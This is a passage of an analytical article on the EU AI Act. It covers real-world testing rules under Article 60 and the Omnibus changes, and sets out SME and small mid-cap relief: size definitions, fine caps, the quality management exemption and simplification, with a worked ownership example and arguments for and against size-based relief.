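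A framework must include most of the conditions in Article 60, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60a* shows that it can omit four: submission of the plan, approval by the authority, registration in the EU database, and outputs that people can reverse and disregard. Omitting the last condition makes sense because nobody can undo a car's braking after it happens. The permission rules are stricter than Article 60 in one respect, since the company and the authority must agree on the testing plan, and silence does not count as agreement. Without compulsory registration, however, outsiders may find these tests even harder to trace.

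How consent works on a public road is also unclear. The Act defines a subject as someone who participates in the test, which covers a passenger who has agreed to ride in the vehicle but probably not a pedestrian crossing in front of it. Road tests would be impossible if a framework required every passer-by's consent. If it required only passengers' consent, pedestrians would bear much of the risk without being asked, and would depend on the general requirement that frameworks ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights.

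### Testing before the high-risk duties apply

Article 60 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. The new testing provisions from the Omnibus began to apply the same day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. Article 60 also requires the Commission to specify the detailed contents of testing plans in an implementing act, but there is no public sign that it has done so.

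The draft that the European Commission published in 2025 covers only sandboxes. The regulatory news service MLex reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that the Commission's main priorities for 2026 were procedural rules for general-purpose AI, sandboxes and the AI Office's supervisory role. Testing plans were not among these priorities, or among the postponed items named in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

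A company can probably still submit a plan, because the Act already defines its basic contents: the test's aims, method, place, population, duration, monitoring and organisation. Until the Commission adds detail, each authority must decide how much information is enough.

No approved test under Article 60 is publicly known. Since the register is closed, this does not prove that there have been none.

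Companies also have little legal reason to use Article 60 at the moment. Until 2 December 2027, a firm can put a CV-screening tool into service without meeting the high-risk requirements, although data protection and discrimination law still apply. Under Article 111, a tool already in service by then will generally stay outside the Act's high-risk rules unless its design changes significantly. A firm that sells its tool now may therefore face fewer duties under the Act than one that tests it first with applicants' consent. The same applies until 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in Annex I products, though manufacturers must still comply with the relevant product laws.

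It is debatable whether Article 60 fully binds companies yet. The Omnibus postponed both the high-risk duties and the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a firm could argue that its tool is not legally high-risk before December 2027. But Parliament and the Council did not postpone Article 60, which refers directly to the systems listed in Annex III. Either way, breaking its conditions has limited consequences for now. A trial that fails to qualify as a test may count as putting the system into service, but that does not yet trigger the high-risk duties.

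Article 60 is already useful to a firm that plans to launch after the deadline or expects to redesign its product, because a test in 2027 can supply evidence for the conformity assessment. Other firms will have much more reason to test first once they can no longer launch without a conformity assessment.

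## Support and exemptions for small companies

Companies of any size can use a sandbox or test a system on real people. In Articles 55 and 55a of its general approach, the Council of the EU added three kinds of help for small companies: public services such as training and advice, lower fees and fines, and exemptions from some of the Act's duties. Negotiators later kept the services almost intact, but cut back one of the two exemptions and dropped the other.

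### Which companies count as small

The Act defines SMEs using a 2003 Commission recommendation and small mid-caps using a 2025 one. To qualify, a company must stay below the staff limit and within at least one of the two financial limits.

| Class | Staff | Annual turnover | Balance sheet total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microenterprise | Fewer than 10 | Up to €2 million | Up to €2 million |
| Small enterprise | Fewer than 50 | Up to €10 million | Up to €10 million |
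| Medium-sized enterprise | Fewer than 250 | Up to €50 million | Up to €43 million |
| Small mid-cap | Fewer than 750 | Up to €150 million | Up to €129 million |

The first three classes make up the SMEs. Start-ups must meet the same limits because they are not a separate class. A company that outgrows its class normally keeps its status until it has exceeded the limits for two years in a row.

Ownership also affects whether a company counts as small. If one company controls another, usually through a majority of the votes, they are linked enterprises, and each must add all of the other's staff and turnover to its own. If one holds at least 25% of another without controlling it, they are partner enterprises, and each adds a share of the other's figures in proportion to the holding.

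### Services, fees and fines

In Article 55, the Council kept the services for SMEs that the Commission had proposed in 2021, such as priority access to sandboxes. It also gave the Commission new tasks, including providing standard templates, running a single information platform and promoting good practice in public procurement of AI.

Article 62 of the Act keeps these services, as Osborne Clarke's edition shows, though the AI Office now has the Commission's tasks. Parliament secured two changes. Only SMEs with a registered office or branch in the EU get priority access, and governments must make it easier for SMEs to help write technical standards. The second change could matter more than it seems, because companies will rely on these standards to show compliance, and small firms can rarely spare someone for a drafting committee.

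The Council also kept the Commission's proposal to reduce conformity assessment fees according to a company's size and market. Article 62 sets no percentage and does not say who should make up the lost income. Since most providers of Annex III systems do their own assessments, the reduction mainly helps firms that need a notified body, such as many makers of medical devices. Parliament also wanted the Commission to review SMEs' compliance costs regularly, but negotiators moved this to a recital, which explains the law without creating a duty.

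The Council set lower ceilings on fines for SMEs than for other companies, based only on worldwide turnover in the previous year. The final Act instead caps fines for large companies at the higher of a fixed amount and a percentage of turnover, and fines for SMEs at the lower of the two.

| Breach | SME ceiling in the Council's text | SME ceiling in the Act | Large-company ceiling in the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
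| Prohibited AI practices | 3% of turnover | €35 million or 7%, whichever is lower | €35 million or 7%, whichever is higher |
| Most other duties | 2% | €15 million or 3%, whichever is lower | €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher |
| False or misleading information to authorities | 1% | €7.5 million or 1%, whichever is lower | €7.5 million or 1%, whichever is higher |

For an SME, the percentage of turnover is almost always lower than the fixed amount. A firm with a turnover of €1 million that broke the high-risk rules could be fined up to €20,000 under the Council's text and €30,000 under the Act. Without the special rule, the ceiling would be €15 million. The Council's caps were more favourable to small firms than the final ones, but the difference is small compared with the protection both provide.

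Read literally, both methods set the maximum fine at zero for a start-up that had no revenue in the previous year, because any percentage of zero is zero. An authority could still order the company to correct its system or withdraw it from the market.

### The exemption from quality management

In Article 55a, the Council exempted microenterprises from the quality management system that Article 17 requires, provided that they had no partner or linked enterprises.

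Providers must put this system in writing, and Article 17 of the Act lists 13 things that it must cover. They include:

- a strategy for complying with the Act, including how the company will handle changes to its system;
- procedures for design, development and quality control;
- tests before, during and after development, and how often the company will carry them out;
- data management, risk management and record-keeping;
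- monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents;
- a description of who in the company is responsible for what.

Much of this compliance work is the same regardless of a company's size. A large manufacturer probably has a compliance department and a quality system it can extend, but a small firm may have to pay a consultant or have the engineers who build its product write the procedures.

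A 2021 study for the Commission by the think tank CEPS and its partners estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain. The setup cost would be 19% to 33% of annual revenue for a firm with a turnover of €1 million, and less than 1% for a firm with €50 million. These figures assume that the company has no such system already. A very small firm could probably manage with something simpler, but even a quarter of the lower estimate would be roughly a year's salary for one employee.

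The Council wrote in a recital that the exemption would cut costs "without affecting the level of protection". This was partly true, because microenterprises still had to meet every other requirement, including risk management, monitoring after sale and incident reporting, which overlap with much of Article 17. Because of this overlap, the exemption would have saved less than the cost of a whole quality system. It mainly removed the duty to organise this work through written procedures and to define who was responsible for it.

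The exemption also left a gap in the conformity assessment. A provider that assesses its own AI system must first check that its quality management system complies with Article 17. A microenterprise without a quality management system could not have done this check, so it would have based its assessment only on the technical documentation and the development process.

Parliament had no equivalent of Article 55a. The Council of the EU's negotiating table of July 2023 shows the article only in the Council's column, with no agreed text. The final Act dropped the exemption and instead let microenterprises comply with "certain elements" of the quality management system in a simplified manner (Article 63, 2024 wording, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu). The Commission must issue guidelines specifying these elements, but the article sets no deadline. Without the guidelines, a firm cannot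 be sure which of the system's 13 items it may simplify, or by how much.

### Example: nine employees and a corporate investor

Suppose a company with nine employees and a turnover of €1 million develops a CV-screening tool. An industrial group with 400 employees and a turnover of €80 million owns 30% of the company but does not control it.

The group is a partner enterprise because it holds at least 25%. The company must therefore add 30% of the group's figures to its own:

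- Staff: 9 + (30% of 400) = 129
- Turnover: €1 million + (30% of €80 million) = €25 million

The company has only nine people but is legally a medium-sized enterprise. It would have failed the Council's test on two grounds, because it is not a microenterprise and it has a partner enterprise. It failed the 2024 version of Article 63 for the same reasons. It still counts as an SME, so it can use the services in Article 62 and benefits from the lower caps on fines.

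If the investor had only two employees, the staff count would be 9.6 and the company could still be a microenterprise, but it would be excluded because it had a partner. If the investor held 24%, it would not be a partner, and the company would qualify. The company would usually also qualify if a venture capital firm held the 30%, because the EU definition lets such investors own up to half of a company without becoming partners, as long as they do not control it.

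A subsidiary must count its whole group's staff when calculating its size, which already stops most large groups from using small subsidiaries to avoid the rules. The condition on partner and linked companies presumably has the same purpose, but it mainly excludes companies that are still small after this count, such as two four-person firms with the same owner in the same line of business.

### The lost exemption for general-purpose AI

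A second exemption in Article 55a freed all SMEs without partner or linked enterprises from the duties that the Council planned for general-purpose AI. These systems can perform many different tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products.

Under Article 4b of the Council's text, a general-purpose system that could be used for a high-risk purpose would have to meet the high-risk requirements, once the Commission had adapted them in an implementing act. Governments agreed to exempt SMEs from these duties before the details were set. A provider of any size could also avoid the duties by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, if it did so in good faith.

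The exemption disappeared along with the rules it belonged to. In the final Act, Parliament and the Council regulated general-purpose AI models, the underlying technology, in a separate chapter. Providers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. Under a recital, SMEs should have simplified ways to comply, but the chapter contains no exemptions based on size. The special caps on fines do not apply to the chapter's duties either.

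The change of structure explains why the old wording could not be kept, but not why negotiators wrote no new exemption. In its July 2023 note, the presidency did not list Article 55a among the differences with Parliament on which it wanted governments to be flexible, and it gave no argument for keeping the article. There are two likely reasons for leaving it out.

A small company can build a powerful model. The French start-up Mistral had fewer than 50 employees when it released its first model in September 2023, during negotiations on the Act. Under the Act, the strictest duties depend on a model's capabilities, which the law presumes to be high if training used more than a set amount of computing power. Some lighter duties do not apply to open-source models. Both criteria are more informative about a model than its developer's number of employees.

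The other reason is that the exemption could have hurt small companies. Article 4b also required providers of general-purpose systems to give other companies the information they needed to comply. If an exempt SME had made a language system, a start-up that built a recruitment tool on it would still have been responsible for the tool but would have had no right to that information. Far more small firms build on other companies' models than develop their own, so removing the exemption probably affected few SMEs directly and may have helped many others.

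### More companies get relief in 2026

The Digital Omnibus extended Article 63, which allows a simplified quality management system, from microenterprises to all SMEs, but kept the condition that they have no partner or linked enterprises. According to its recitals, the change was meant to make compliance easier for more innovators. An independent company with 240 employees can now use the simplified system, but the nine-person company in the example still cannot.

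Parliament and the Council also gave small mid-caps some of the help that had been reserved for SMEs. They reasoned that these companies grow faster and are more innovative than SMEs but face similar administrative burdens, and that a growing company should not suddenly become subject to the rules for large enterprises.

| Measure | SMEs | Small mid-caps |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified form for technical documentation (Article 11) | Yes | Yes |
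| Simplified quality management system (Article 63) | Yes, without partner or linked enterprises | No |
| Priority access to national sandboxes (Article 62) | Yes, if based or with a branch in the EU | No |
| Priority access to an EU-level sandbox (Article 57) | Yes | Yes |
| Lower conformity assessment fees (Article 62) | Yes | No |
| Lower caps on fines (Article 99) | Yes | Yes, except for prohibited practices |

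The documentation form may be the most useful of these changes for companies that need outside assessment, because notified bodies must accept it. The Council's 2022 text would have let SMEs submit "any equivalent documentation" unless the authority considered it inappropriate, giving them more freedom but less certainty that their documents would be accepted.

For small mid-caps, the cap on fines makes the largest difference, at least in theory. A company with a turnover of €100 million that breaks the high-risk rules now faces a maximum fine of €3 million instead of €15 million. The maximum for using a prohibited practice is still €35 million.

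Small mid-caps do not get the simplified quality management system in Article 63, but they benefit from a similar rule in Article 17. That article already required every provider's system to be proportionate to the size of its organisation, and it now mentions SMEs and small mid-caps specifically. Providers must still apply the rigour needed to make their AI systems comply. How much Article 63 adds to Article 17 will depend on the Commission's guidelines.

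### Fixed costs and unequal risks

The argument for giving smaller companies relief is that compliance has fixed costs. If a quality system costs a small firm a quarter of its revenue and a large competitor less than 1%, the law favours the large competitor even though both have the same duties. Some small firms may abandon high-risk products or sell themselves to a larger company. Customers would then have fewer suppliers, and the remaining systems would not necessarily be safer.

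The objection to exempting small companies is that risk does not depend on company size. A nine-person firm can sell its CV-screening tool to hundreds of employers, and an applicant whom the tool wrongly rejects is no better off because its developer is small. The Act classifies systems as high-risk by their use, regardless of who made them. In some respects, small firms may need written procedures more than large ones do. If the only engineer who understands how the team tested a model leaves, the company may be unable to check whether an update has made the model less accurate.

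This objection is weak against the services, because training, templates and advice make compliance cheaper, and may improve it, without lowering the standard. Lower fines weaken deterrence somewhat, but a fine of 3% of turnover can still hurt a small firm, and a €15 million fine would bankrupt it. The objection is strongest against the Council's full exemption from quality management, which removed a safeguard without reducing the products' potential for harm.

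The simplified system is easier to defend, at least for microenterprises. Nine people who work in the same room do not need an elaborate chain of approvals, and a short document can record who tests each update and who handles complaints. This reasoning is weaker for companies with 200 employees, which can better afford a full system and whose teams may not know what others have changed. Since most EU companies are SMEs, simplified compliance could become the norm for European providers, and mainly large enterprises would use the full version.

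The relief depends on staff numbers and turnover, which are much easier to verify than a system's reach and which a company knows before it launches a product. Parliament and the Council could have based it on reach instead, such as the number of people a system assesses each year. That would have excluded a small firm whose tool ranked millions of applicants but still covered one with a few local customers.
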